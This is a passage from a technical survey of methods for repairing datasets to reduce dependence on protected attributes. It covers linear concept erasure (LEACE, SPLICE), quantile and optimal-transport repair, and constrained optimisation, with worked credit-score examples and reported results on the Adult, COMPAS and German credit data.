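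If the dataset has only one feature, Â is a rescaled copy of it, and the formula subtracts all of its variation. In the running example, every applicant would have a score of 50, and the average squared change would be 100, compared with 25 for the Correlation Remover. In general, LEACE's average squared change is 1/R² times the Correlation Remover's, where R² is the share of the variance of A that the features predict linearly. For the 25 weak proxies in the earlier example, R² is about 0.2, so LEACE's average squared change to each column is about five times as large. If the features predict A perfectly, the two methods give the same result. Belrose and colleagues also derive Oracle LEACE, which uses the true A for every record and is identical to the Correlation Remover at α = 1.

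"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" tested the method on embeddings of short biographies from the language model BERT. After the edit, a linear classifier could no longer predict gender better than chance. Accuracy in predicting a person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the difference rose to 0.158, only a fifth below the original. The refitted result is the relevant one for dataset repair, because others train new models on the repaired data.

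The difference can persist because it is measured between men and women in the same profession, while LEACE equalises the means of men and women across all professions combined. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts this overall guarantee with a stricter one that holds within each label.

### Keeping chosen signals

Removing everything that correlates with A can also remove information about Y. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a constraint to LEACE that keeps every feature's covariance with Y unchanged. The resulting method, SPLICE, makes the smallest squared change that meets this constraint and removes all correlation with A. It requires that A and Y correlate with different directions in the data, so it cannot repair a single column.

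The extra constraint makes no difference to some models. Holsteg and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regressions without regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients) make the same predictions whether they are trained on data from LEACE or SPLICE. Both methods remove the same direction, and an invertible linear map connects their outputs, so adjusting the regression's coefficients can cancel the difference. Preserving covariance with Y can help when the model uses regularisation or isn't retrained after the edit.

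In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to remove one signal while protecting a closely related one. They edited the weights of language models, not a dataset, to stop a model from assuming that a salesperson is a man while it continued to treat "king" as male. They proved that LEACE leaves the protected signal intact if the two signals are independent given the features and correlate with the features along perpendicular directions. Holsteg and colleagues show that the directions need to be perpendicular after whitening, and directions that are perpendicular in the original data may not be.

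Limisiewicz and colleagues consider their independence assumption unrealistic, so in practice they use a rule without a guarantee. They split the data into separate directions and measure how strongly each covaries with stereotypes and with factual gender. They keep a direction only if it covaries weakly with stereotypes relative to factual gender, with a cutoff ratio of 0.05 in the main experiments. They find these directions using 11 sentence templates with 219 gender-stereotyped professions and 13 pairs of words such as "king" and "queen".

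In Llama 2 13B, an open language model, the method cut the influence of stereotypes on the choice between "he" and "she" by 51% and kept 64% of the influence of factual gender. The same procedure with plain LEACE cut the stereotype effect more, by 60%, but kept only 49% of the factual effect. In the smaller 7B model, the two versions differed little. Even with the factual signal protected, the edits to the 13B model erased 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender in each layer, because the stereotype and factual signals overlap.

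### What linear removal leaves behind

If groups differ only in their means, as in the running example with normal scores, full removal makes their distributions identical, but any other difference remains. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models* (2025) divides the unfairness of a linear model into gaps in the mean of its predictions and gaps in their variance, and subtraction closes only the gaps in the mean. For the narrow and wide groups of the earlier example, the slope b is zero, so the Correlation Remover returns their scores unchanged.

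A linear score can rank one group above the other even when the group means are equal, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out. Suppose everyone in one group scores 50, while nine in ten members of the other score 51 and the rest score 41. Both means are 50, but a random member of the second group outranks a random member of the first 90% of the time.

Subtraction can also reveal group membership in a new way. Suppose the original credit scores are whole numbers. With α = 0.826, the repair subtracts 4.13 points from one group's scores and adds 4.13 to the other's, so the repaired scores end in .87 in the first group and .13 in the second. The correlation is 0.1, but the decimals identify everyone's group, and a flexible model such as a decision tree could learn to use them. Rounding the scores removes the decimals, but it reduces each shift to 4 points and raises the correlation back to 0.115.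 Yes-or-no columns have the same problem, since subtracting a fraction from 0 and 1 gives each group its own pair of values.

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) warn in *Confound-leakage* that removing an unwanted variable in this way can leak it into a model. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a possible case. Its models predicted test results slightly better after the removal of sex, age and education, although removal should have left them with less information. The paper attributes the improvement to the removal step leaking these traits into the features. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) also found, in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, that complex models could predict A after the Correlation Remover was applied.

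Erasing non-linear dependence is much harder. Belrose and colleagues note that earlier attempts used kernels, functions that let a linear method capture some curved relationships, but that a repair fitted with one kernel generalised poorly to others. They conjecture that no practical method can hide A from every possible model without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the features could contain A in encrypted form, and finding it to remove it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

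## Matching the distributions of the groups

Subtracting a group difference equalises only the group means. A stricter repair gives every group the same distribution of X, which makes X independent of A. X then has zero correlation, mutual information and HGR with A. A lender who uses X alone will approve every group at the same rate, whatever cutoff the lender chooses.

### Quantile repair

Feldman and colleagues match the distributions by comparing people only with members of their own group. Their method, quantile repair, has three steps:

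1. Find each person's rank within the group, Fₐ(x), which is the share of group a with a value of x or less.
2. For each rank u, look up the value Qₐ(u) that holds this rank in each group, and take the median of these values, Q_M(u). With two groups, the median is the midpoint.
3. Give each person the value at the same rank in this "median" distribution: x′ = Q_M(Fₐ(x)).

The table shows these steps for three people from each group, with average scores of 55 and 45 as in the running example. The last two columns show a partial repair that moves each score halfway.

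| Rank in group | First group | Second group | Full repair, both groups | Half repair, first group | Half repair, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 48 | 40 | 44 | 46 | 42 |
| Middle | 56 | 44 | 50 | 53 | 47 |
| Highest | 61 | 51 | 56 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

After the full repair, both groups have scores of 44, 50 and 56, so knowing a person's score doesn't help predict their group. The Correlation Remover would have produced 43, 51 and 56 in the first group and 45, 49 and 56 in the second, so a score of 43 would still identify a person as a member of the first group.

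If the groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the two methods give the same result. They differ for the narrow and wide groups, whose scores the Correlation Remover does not change. Quantile repair gives both groups a standard deviation of 10, halfway between the original 5 and 15. Someone in the narrow group with a score of 60 and someone in the wide group with a score of 80 are both two standard deviations above the mean of 50, so both receive a 70.

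Ranking people within groups has a precedent in university admissions. A Texas rule admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas, and the school a student attends correlates with race. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their method resembles selection practices that have faced legal scrutiny.

Real groups rarely have the same size, so Feldman and colleagues divide every group into as many rank bands as the smallest group has members, and use the median value in each band. If 20 of 1,000 people belong to a minority, the repaired column has at most 20 distinct values, and each band holds 49 members of the majority.

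Their method also requires an ordered column, so they drop unordered categories such as occupation before the repair. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) handles categories and ties by adapting a procedure from Johndrow and Lum's *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017). The procedure gives each person a random rank within the range that their value occupies. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group own their home. Homeowners take up the top 60% of ranks in the first group but the top 50% in the combined population. Each owner in the first group then has a one-in-six chance of becoming a non-owner in the repaired data, and each non-owner in the second group has the same chance of becoming an owner. Both groups end up with 50% owners, but the repaired data is wrong about whether some people own their home.

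### Optimal transport and the barycentre

Quantile repair is a case of optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the least total cost of movement. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) traces the subject to Gaspard Monge, who studied it in 1781 as a problem in military logistics.

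The usual cost of moving a value is the squared distance. In the example with three people per group, pairing people by rank (48 with 40, 56 with 44, 61 with 51) costs 64 + 144 + 100 = 308. Pairing 48 with 44 and 56 with 40 instead raises the total to 372. For a single column, pairing by rank is always cheapest. The average cost of the cheapest pairing is the squared Wasserstein distance between the groups:

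W²(X₀, X₁) = ∫ (Q₁(u) − Q₀(u))² du, over all ranks u from 0 to 1

Here it is 308/3, or about 102.7.

Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, use the Wasserstein barycentre as the common target. This is the distribution with the smallest average squared Wasserstein distance to the groups, weighted by their shares of the population. For one column and two groups, its value at each rank is the weighted mean of the groups' values:

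Q_B(u) = p·Q₁(u) + (1 − p)·Q₀(u)

With two equally large groups, this is the same as Feldman and colleagues' target. With unequal groups, the weights preserve the overall mean. If the higher-scoring group in the running example made up 90% of the people, the overall mean would be 54. The barycentre would keep it at 54, but a target halfway between the groups would lower it to 50.

No repair that makes X independent of A has a smaller average squared change than moving both groups to their barycentre. Any such repair must move both groups onto a common distribution. The average squared change in each group is then at least the squared Wasserstein distance from that group to the common distribution, and the barycentre minimises the weighted average of these squared distances. For two groups, the minimum is p(1 − p)·W². In the three-person example it is 102.7/4, or about 25.7.

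The variance of X falls by exactly the same amount. At each rank, the barycentre replaces the groups' values with their mean, and the average of several squares exceeds the square of their average by the average squared deviation. Averaging over all ranks gives

var(X) − var(X′) = average squared change

In the three-person example, the variance falls from 49.7 to 24. Most of the loss is the between-group variance of 25, and the rest comes from the groups' slightly different shapes. The narrow and wide groups have no between-group variance, but their overall variance still falls from 125 to 100 because the wide group's variance falls by more than the narrow group's rises.

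*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* avoids this loss by mapping each group onto a different target, the distribution of X in the whole population. For a continuous feature, this preserves the overall mean, variance and shape exactly. In the running example, it keeps the standard deviation at 10 by spreading people out within their groups, and the average squared change rises from 25 to only about 27.

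With any of these targets, the repair preserves the order of people within each group. Repairing several columns this way, one at a time, also preserves the rank correlations between them within each group, because everyone keeps the same rank in every column. Ordinary correlations within a group can change a little because the spacing between values changes.

Del Barrio and colleagues justify the barycentre with a bound on prediction error. Suppose that within each group, the probability of a positive outcome changes by at most K per unit of X, and let d be the square root of the average squared change that the repair makes to X. Then the best classifier on the repaired data has an error rate at most 2√2·K·d higher than the best classifier on the original X and A. The barycentre minimises d and therefore the bound, but the bound can be loose. If each point of credit score changes the chance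 of repayment by at most one percentage point and d is 5, the bound on the extra error is 14 percentage points.

### Geometric and random repair

Feldman and colleagues offer a partial repair for users who want to retain more of the original signal. Their geometric repair moves every value a fraction λ of the way to its target:

x′ = (1 − λ)x + λ·Q_M(Fₐ(x))

If the groups differ only in their means, λ has the same effect as the strength α of the Correlation Remover, so the credit score again needs a λ of about 0.83 to reach a correlation of 0.1. A second version, combinatorial repair, uses only values that already occur in the data. It can reverse the order of two people in the same group, but the two versions performed similarly in tests.

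In these tests, Feldman and colleagues measured usefulness as one minus a classifier's balanced error rate in predicting the label. Full repair of the Adult data by sex reduced usefulness from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Some partial repairs overcorrected and produced disparate impact ratios above 1. Repairing Adult for sex and race together reduced usefulness about as much as whichever of the two single repairs reduced it more. Feldman and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dataset, which left enough people in each subgroup.

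Del Barrio and colleagues object that geometric repair can leave the group perfectly predictable even when λ is large. For example, suppose one group has scores spread evenly between 60 and 70, and an equally large group has scores between 30 and 40. The barycentre runs from 45 to 55. With λ = 0.5, the first group's scores lie between 52.5 and 62.5 and the second's between 37.5 and 47.5. The group can still be identified from any score, because the two ranges do not overlap until λ exceeds two thirds.

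The relevant measure here is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of values. Del Barrio and colleagues prove that it determines how well anyone can predict A from X:

lowest balanced error rate = (1 − total variation distance)/2

Their alternative, random repair, independently moves each record all the way to its target with probability λ and otherwise keeps its original value. The moved records, a share λ of each group, then have the same distribution in both groups, so the total variation distance between the groups is at most 1 − λ, and no classifier can have a balanced error rate below λ/2. With λ = 0.5 in the last example, the lowest possible error is 0.25 instead of 0.

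This advantage disappears when the groups overlap as much as they do in the running example. Random repair needs a λ of 0.82 to bring the correlation down to 0.1, almost the same as geometric repair, and the lowest balanced error rate is 0.46 for both. Random repair also has a larger average squared change, about 21 compared with 17. And if two people in the same group have the same score, it can move one of them 5 points and leave the other unchanged.

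Del Barrio and colleagues compared the two methods on five numerical columns of the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on unrepaired records, then repaired a test set of 2,500 people and ran both models on it. The disparate impact ratio was about 0.5 for both models before the repair. The table shows how much repair each model needed to reach the four-fifths level, based on a confidence interval.

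| Model | Error before repair | Random repair | Geometric repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.6% | λ = 0.3, error 20.7% | λ = 0.55, error 21.4% |
| Random forest | 16.8% | λ = 0.5, error 19.3% | λ = 0.5, error 20.8% |

Random repair caused fewer errors with both models, but geometric repair gave the random forest a higher disparate impact ratio at larger values of λ. Neither model was trained on repaired data, so the experiment shows how repaired inputs affect an existing model. A retrained model could respond differently.

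The preference for random repair also depends on how one measures disparity. Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, measure it by the Wasserstein distance between the groups' predicted outcomes, and measure prediction error by squared loss. Under these measures, moving every outcome part of the way to the barycentre gives the best possible trade-off between disparity and error.

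### Why repairing column by column can fail

Feldman and colleagues repair each column separately, so the columns can still reveal A in combination, as in the earlier example of the two coin flips. Johndrow and Lum pointed out this gap in 2017.

Suppose X and Z each follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. Their correlation is 0.8 in the first group and −0.8 in the second. Each column already has the same distribution in both groups, so quantile repair changes nothing. Yet people whose X and Z are both above 50 or both below it mostly belong to the first group, and guessing the group this way is wrong only about 20% of the time.

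Decisions based on the sum of the two columns can still discriminate. High values of X and Z reinforce each other in the first group and cancel out in the second, so the sum has a standard deviation of 19.0 in the first group and 6.3 in the second, the same three-to-one ratio as in the wide and narrow groups. A lender who approves the top tenth of applicants by the sum therefore has a disparate impact ratio of about 0.03, even though each column on its own passes every test of independence.

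Column-by-column repair preserves the relationships between columns within each group. This is an advantage, except that if those relationships differ between groups, they can still be used to identify a record's group.

One remedy is to repair the columns in sequence. After repairing X, the procedure ranks each person's Z only among members of the same group with similar values of X. The target for Z must also vary with the repaired X, or the repair will erase the relationship between the columns along with the group difference. Each further column requires comparisons among people who match on more features, and such people soon become scarce. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* describes a sequential adjustment but adjusts each feature separately in its own application, which gives up joint independence.

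### Transporting whole records

Optimal transport can instead move all columns at once. Let cᵢⱼ be the squared distance between record i of one group and record j of the other, added up over all columns. The method chooses weights γᵢⱼ, which state how much of record i to pair with record j, to

- minimise Σ cᵢⱼγᵢⱼ
- subject to γᵢⱼ ≥ 0, with the weights of each record adding up to 1/n₀ in the first group and 1/n₁ in the second.

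The two groups have n₀ and n₁ records. The repair then maps each pair with a positive weight to a point between its two records. Columns with large values, such as income in dollars, dominate the distances unless the user rescales those columns first.

If the groups differ in size, their records cannot all be paired one to one. With two people in one group and three in the other, each person has a weight of 1/2 in the first group and 1/3 in the second, so a person in the smaller group has to pair with at least two people in the larger one. Del Barrio and colleagues consider two ways to handle this. One splits a record into several weighted copies, which gives both groups exactly the same repaired points. The other averages the copies into a single record, which keeps the dataset at its original size but leaves the groups slightly different.

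They tested both on the 2,500 Adult records, together with column-by-column repair:

| Full repair | Logistic regression: error | Disparate impact ratio | Random forest: error | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Column by column | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Whole records, averaged | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Whole records, split | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

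Splitting did best on both measures. Its ratio is exactly 1 by construction, because any model gives identical sets of points identical predictions. Repairing each column separately came close to parity, and its 95% confidence intervals include 1, so the failure described above was not severe in these five columns. Averaging whole records did slightly worse than repairing each column separately, which suggests that most of the benefit of multivariate transport depends on splitting.

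Moving whole records solves the problem of the opposite correlations, but it does so by removing the strong relationship between the columns within each group. In the group with the correlation of 0.8, the repair shrinks the spread of the sum of X and Z by a third and doubles the spread of their difference. In the other group, it does the reverse. Both groups end up with uncorrelated columns and a standard deviation of 8.9 in each column, which hides which group a record came from.

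The other drawback is the amount of computation. About a third of the people in Adult are women, so a repair by sex has to consider more than 500 million pairs of records. According to De-Diego and colleagues, computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of records, so doubling the dataset makes the repair take about eight times as long. Xu and Strohmer reduce the computation by restricting the repair to affine maps, which shift, stretch and rotate each group's data as a whole. These maps remain efficient with many columns and also apply to new records. They can align the groups' means and covariances, which is enough to match normal distributions, but other differences in shape can remain.

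*Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter* (Farokhi, 2021) uses total variation distance instead of the Wasserstein distance. The repair may randomly change each combination of feature values into another. The probabilities of these changes are chosen to minimise the total variation distance between the original and repaired data, features and label together, while keeping the distance between the groups below a chosen limit. The distance between the original and repaired data bounds the change in any model's accuracy, and the distance between the groups bounds the difference between their outcomes.

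Total variation measures how much of the data changes, but not how far the values move. Changing a score from 48 to 49 counts the same as changing it from 48 to 61. Total variation is therefore better suited to categories such as occupation, which have no natural distance between them, than to scores or incomes.

Farokhi applied the method to weekly working hours and years of education in Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. With the limit set at 0.1, men and women had similar distributions at long working hours, but women were still more common at short hours. With a limit of zero, the distributions were identical. Farokhi considers the approach much easier to compute than a Wasserstein barycentre because it is a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. Even so, doubling the number of possible combinations of values can multiply the running time by 64.

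### Repairing archived and new records

A transport plan covers only the records used to compute it. In the three-person example, the repair moved the first group's score of 48 to 44 and its score of 56 to 50. The plan does not specify where to move a new member's score of 50, which lies between 48 and 56, and recomputing the plan for every new applicant takes a lot of computation.

Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, learn the repair from a small "research" sample in which every person's group is known, then apply it to a much larger archive:

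1. Estimate each group's distribution of a feature at a grid of evenly spaced values.
2. Compute the barycentre and a transport plan from each grid point to the barycentre.
3. Assign each archived value at random to one of its two neighbouring grid points, favouring the closer one.
4. Draw the repaired value at random from the targets that the plan lists for that grid point.

Langbridge and colleagues repair each feature separately, because a grid covering several features at once would be too large. With 50 points per feature, five features would need more than 300 million grid points. They acknowledge that this neglects the correlations between features. They also repair people with and without a college education separately, to remove only the dependence on A that remains within each education group.

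In a simulation, they learned the repair from 500 records and applied it to 5,000 others. They measured dependence on A with a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the groups have identical distributions. For the first of two features, the divergence fell from 7.5 to 0.09 in the 500 records and from 6.3 to 0.39 in the other 5,000. A grid of about 30 points was fine enough.

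The results were weaker on real data. Langbridge and colleagues used a research sample of 10,000 Adult records to repair an archive of another 35,222. The repair reduced the archive's dependence on sex from 1.31 to 0.37 for working hours, but only from 0.55 to 0.31 for age. Before the repair, both features depended on sex about half as much in the archive as in the research sample. Langbridge and colleagues take this as a sign that the data's distribution changed from one part to the other. But Adult comes from a single survey, so estimation error may partly explain the difference.

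The method assumes stationarity, and a repair can do harm when this fails. A plan learned from the running example subtracts 5 points from one group and adds 5 to the other. If the group means later converge to 52 and 48, the same plan turns them into 47 and 53. This reverses the correlation between score and group and increases its size from 0.23 to 0.33. The research sample must also cover the full range of values in the archive, and the archive must record each person's group or allow an accurate estimate of it.

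A sample may also contain too few members of a small group to estimate that group's distribution. In *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport*, Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024) keep collecting records from each subgroup until another record barely changes the estimate. In simulations, this worked equally well for categories as small as 2.5% of the population.

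They also compared the method with geometric repair on the Adult data. Geometric repair left only 0.3% of the original dependence on sex in the age column but tripled it in the capital loss column, possibly because most people report no capital loss and averaging over many tied records can give each group its own slightly different values. The new method reduced the dependence in capital loss by 44% in the records it had learned from and by 70% in others. For age, it reduced the dependence by more than 99% in the records it had learned from and by 86% in others. Langbridge and colleagues still call the stationarity assumption "particularly restrictive".

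De-Diego and colleagues extend a transport plan to new records without random draws. Their method preserves cyclical monotonicity, which extends the idea of keeping people in order from one column to several. It first divides the space of possible records into regions and gives every new record in a region the repaired value of one original record. A smoothing step then removes the jumps at the borders, so similar people receive similar values. Smoothing matters most where data are sparse and can be left out where records are dense.

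They tested the method on the German credit data, which cover 1,000 people, and used being 25 or younger as the protected attribute. They learned how to repair the credit amounts from one part of the data and applied the repair to the rest. Accuracy hardly changed, but only some of the three classifiers they tried became clearly fairer. The method assumes that new records come from the same distribution as the old ones. It also requires knowing each new person's group to choose the right map, a requirement that *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) removes.

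## Solving for new feature values under explicit constraints

With subtraction and distribution matching, the user chooses a procedure, which determines the repaired data's mean, variance and correlations. The user can instead specify these statistics as constraints and solve for the closest dataset that meets them. For a single feature, a short formula gives the solution.

### The closed-form repair

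Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of X, and r its correlation with A. The task is to choose the X′ that

- minimises the average squared change, E(X′ − X)²
- subject to a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ
- and |corr(X′, A)| ≤ τ.

If r is already within the threshold, X needs no repair. Suppose that r is positive and larger than τ (if it is negative, the signs reverse). Let A* be A rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then X splits into two parts around its mean:

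X = μ + rσA* + W

With two groups, W is each person's deviation from their group's mean. W is uncorrelated with A and has standard deviation σ√(1 − r²). Any candidate X′ can likewise be written as μ + tσA* + W′, where t is the correlation between X′ and A.

Since X and X′ have the same mean and variance, expanding the square gives

E(X′ − X)² = 2σ²(1 − corr(X, X′))

The best repair is therefore the one most strongly correlated with the original. That correlation is at most rt + √((1 − r²)(1 − t²)), and it reaches this maximum when W′ is a rescaled copy of W. The maximum rises with t until t equals r, so the best permitted value of t is τ. For a person in group a, the repair is

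x′ = μₐ′ + (x − μₐ) · √((1 − τ²)/(1 − r²))

The new group means are μ₁′ = μ + τσ√((1 − p)/p) and μ₀′ = μ − τσ√(p/(1 − p)), where p is the first group's share. These means set the gap between the groups to the target, and stretching the deviations within each group then restores the original variance.

In the running example, the group means move from 55 and 45 to 51 and 49, and the stretch is √(0.99/0.75), or about 1.149. The table compares this repair with two simpler ones.

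| Repair | Group means | Standard deviation | Correlation with A | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the means only | 51 and 49 | 8.72 | 0.115 | 4.00 |
| Correlation Remover, α = 0.826 | 50.87 and 49.13 | 8.70 | 0.100 | 4.13 |
| Closed form | 51 and 49 | 10.00 | 0.100 | 4.20 |

Moving only the means is the same as using the Correlation Remover with α = 0.8, so it again falls just short of the target. Keeping the standard deviation at 10 raises the typical change only slightly, from 4.13 points to 4.20.

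The stretch affects people differently depending on their position in the group. In the first group, a score of 65 drops by 2.5 points and a score of 45 drops by 5.5. In the second group, almost everyone gains points, but anyone who scored below about 18 loses them. If the scores are normally distributed, that is roughly one person in a thousand.

### Adding further constraints

The formula does not control the feature's correlations with other columns. Suppose income has a correlation of 0.6 with the credit score and 0.5 with the group. The repair lowers the correlation between score and income to 0.45. Keeping it at 0.6 adds a constraint, but the problem still has an exact solution. This solution subtracts 5.3 points from everyone in the first group, adds 5.3 to everyone in the second, and then adds 2.7 points for each standard deviation by which a person's income exceeds the average. The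 root-mean-square change rises to 4.6 points.

This preserves the correlation by making the new credit score depend partly on income, so two people from the same group with the same original score now receive different scores if their incomes differ. The extra constraint also can't preserve every correlation. If income had a correlation of 0.9 with the group, a column with a correlation of 0.1 with the group could have a correlation of at most about 0.52 with income.

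Whether a solver can handle more constraints depends mainly on convexity. A set of constraints is convex if the average of any two datasets that satisfy it also satisfies it. Squared change is a convex objective, so with convex constraints any local minimum is the global minimum, and standard software finds it reliably.

| Constraint on the repaired column | Convex? |
|---|---|
| Fixed mean | Yes |
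| Limit on covariance with A, Y or an unrepaired feature | Yes |
| Lower and upper bounds on values | Yes |
| Cap on the change to each record | Yes |
| Variance of at most σ² | Yes |
| Variance of exactly σ², or at least σ² | No |
| Fixed correlation between two columns under repair | No |
| Fixed autocorrelation | No |
| Whole-number values | No |

The variance constraint is not convex, because averaging two different columns with the same variance usually produces a column with smaller variance. The closed form gets around this only because its other constraints are simple. When there are also bounds or caps, a practical approach is to drop the lower limit on the variance, solve the resulting convex problem, and stretch the solution to restore the variance. But stretching can push values out of bounds. On a scale from 20 to 80, the closed form turns a first-group score of 25 into 16.5,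 and clipping it to 20 changes the mean again.

Caps on individual changes can easily conflict with the target. If no score may change by more than 4 points, the credit score problem has no solution. Moving the group means to 51 and 49 already requires changing every score by the full 4 points, so the scores cannot also be stretched.

Rounding the repaired scores causes a subtler problem when all the original scores are whole numbers. The correlation stays very close to 0.1, but the stretch has spaced the scores 1.149 points apart, so rounding skips some numbers, and different ones in each group. Nobody in the first group can receive a 55, and nobody in the second can receive a 53, so either score reveals the person's group. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on the decimals, fills these gaps. An integer programme, which searches only whole-number solutions, could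 build the rounding into the optimisation. Vidal and Ferry note that many such problems are hard in the worst case, but that leading solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

A limited search found no published method that enforces correlation, moment and temporal constraints together (moments are statistics such as the mean and variance). Several methods enforce some of these constraints. LEACE has a closed form, but it removes all covariance with A and lets the variance shrink. SPLICE, by Holstege and colleagues, also holds the covariance with Y fixed, but not the variance. Farokhi limits the distance between whole distributions but doesn't limit any moment separately.

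### Hard limits and penalties

All the constraints so far are hard limits, which a solution must satisfy. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the objective instead. For example, one could minimise

E(X′ − X)² + λ · (between-group variance of X′)

The solution keeps the deviations within each group unchanged and divides the gap between the groups by 1 + λ. The Correlation Remover gives the same result with α = λ/(1 + λ), so using it amounts to imposing a soft constraint.

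The same weight λ can leave different correlations in different columns, so it does not correspond to any particular threshold. With λ = 4, the repair closes 80% of the gap in any column, which reduces a correlation of 0.5 to 0.115 but a correlation of 0.9 only to 0.38. To meet a threshold, the user has to find a suitable λ for each column by trial or calculation. In a convex problem with feasible limits, some set of weights generally gives the same solution as imposing the limits directly, but a non-convex problem may have no such weights.

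Penalties have the advantage of always producing an answer. When hard limits conflict, the solver reports that no solution exists and the user has to relax a limit, whereas a penalty method returns a compromise that may miss the target without any warning. According to Vidal and Ferry, developers who train models by gradient descent usually turn fairness constraints into penalties, while mathematical programming can enforce them exactly. For dataset repair, it makes sense to set a hard limit on the correlation with A, which someone may later have to certify, and use penalties for the statistics that can change a little.

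### Optimized Pre-processing

The variance constraint becomes convex if the repair is random. Suppose X takes a limited number of values, and the unknowns are the probabilities of changing each value into each other value. The expected means of X′ and its square, and the expected covariance of X′ with A, are all linear in these probabilities, so a standard linear programme can fix the mean and variance of X′ and limit its correlation with A. These constraints hold only on average over the random draws.

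Calmon, Wei and colleagues, in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, use random changes of this kind but apply them to the features and the label together. For every combination of A, X and Y, their method finds the probability of changing the record to each possible X′ and Y′. The optimisation

- minimises the distance between the joint distributions of (X′, Y′) and (X, Y)
- subject to |P(Y′ = y | a₁)/P(Y′ = y | a₂) − 1| ≤ ε for each outcome y and every pair of groups
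- and an expected distortion of at most c for every combination of A, X and Y.

The first limit controls discrimination in the labels. It applies to each pair of groups in both orders, so the lower rate is at least 1/(1 + ε) times the higher one. Setting ε = 0.25 corresponds to the four-fifths rule. The second limit protects individuals: the user assigns a penalty to every possible change, and the average penalty may not exceed c for any type of person. The problem is convex for common measures of distance, including total variation distance.

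An earlier version of the work gives the most detailed picture of what such a repair does. Calmon and colleagues applied it to about 5,000 COMPAS records, with race and sex as protected attributes and age, charge and number of prior crimes as features. Moving a person to a neighbouring age category had a cost of 1, and changing the label from "reoffended" to "did not reoffend" had a cost of 2. The opposite change of label had a cost of 10,000, which practically ruled it out. With ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the share of people recorded as reoffending changed as follows:

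| Group | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The method equalised the groups mostly by changing recorded outcomes. For nearly a third of the African-American men recorded as reoffending, it changed the outcome to not reoffending. The changes to features also had side effects. The method moved some men under 25 into the 25-to-45 category, and the reoffending rate rose among white men in that category with one to three prior crimes.

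The two limits can conflict. With c = 0.25, Calmon and colleagues found no solution once ε fell to around 0.2, while the original data already met any limit above 0.59. Their software therefore first checks whether a solution exists, as they explain in a short summary of the method. *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for a related convex problem, where a solution always exists above some minimum distortion limit but never below it. The remaining discrimination is a convex function of the distortion limit, so each equal relaxation of the limit reduces discrimination by no more than the one before.

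In the published version, Calmon and colleagues trained logistic regressions and random forests on repaired COMPAS and Adult data, with ε set to 0.05 and 0.1. Discrimination in the predictions fell close to these targets, but AUC also fell. On COMPAS, AUC fell more than with learning fair representations (LFR), an earlier method that replaces each record with a new encoding. On Adult, LFR removed little discrimination at its recommended settings.

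In the conference's public reviews of *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017), several reviewers objected that LFR had not been tuned for this comparison. One of them also thought the losses in AUC were large enough to question the method's practicality, and pointed out that a cap on expected distortion still permits rare but drastic changes. With a cap of 0.3, for example, a person could face a 3% chance of a change with a distortion of 10. Assigning very large distortion values, such as the 10,000 above, prevents this, but only for changes that the user thought to rule out.

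The method also becomes harder to apply as the number of features grows, because it needs a reliable estimate of how common each combination of values is. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million possible combinations, far more than the number of people in Adult. In the Adult experiment, Calmon and colleagues used only two features, age in decades and education in years.

The method does not limit how strongly the features correlate with A. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of standardised descriptions of bias mitigation methods, lists the fairness guarantee as applying to the dataset and not to a model's outcomes. Calmon and colleagues show that the guarantee also holds for an accurate model that is allowed to use A. If the model is not allowed to use A, the guarantee holds only if A adds no information about Y′ once X′ is known, and adding that condition makes the problem non-convex.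 One remedy is to keep the original relationship between features and label and change only the features, but there may then be no solution that satisfies the constraints.

### Group-blind transport with tolerances

The closed form and Optimized Pre-processing both require each person's group, but US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race or sex. Zhou and Mareček, in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, instead apply the same map to everyone. To find it, they need only the distribution of X in each group of the wider population, for example from a census. They assume the dataset is an unbiased sample of that population.

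For each value i of the feature, let

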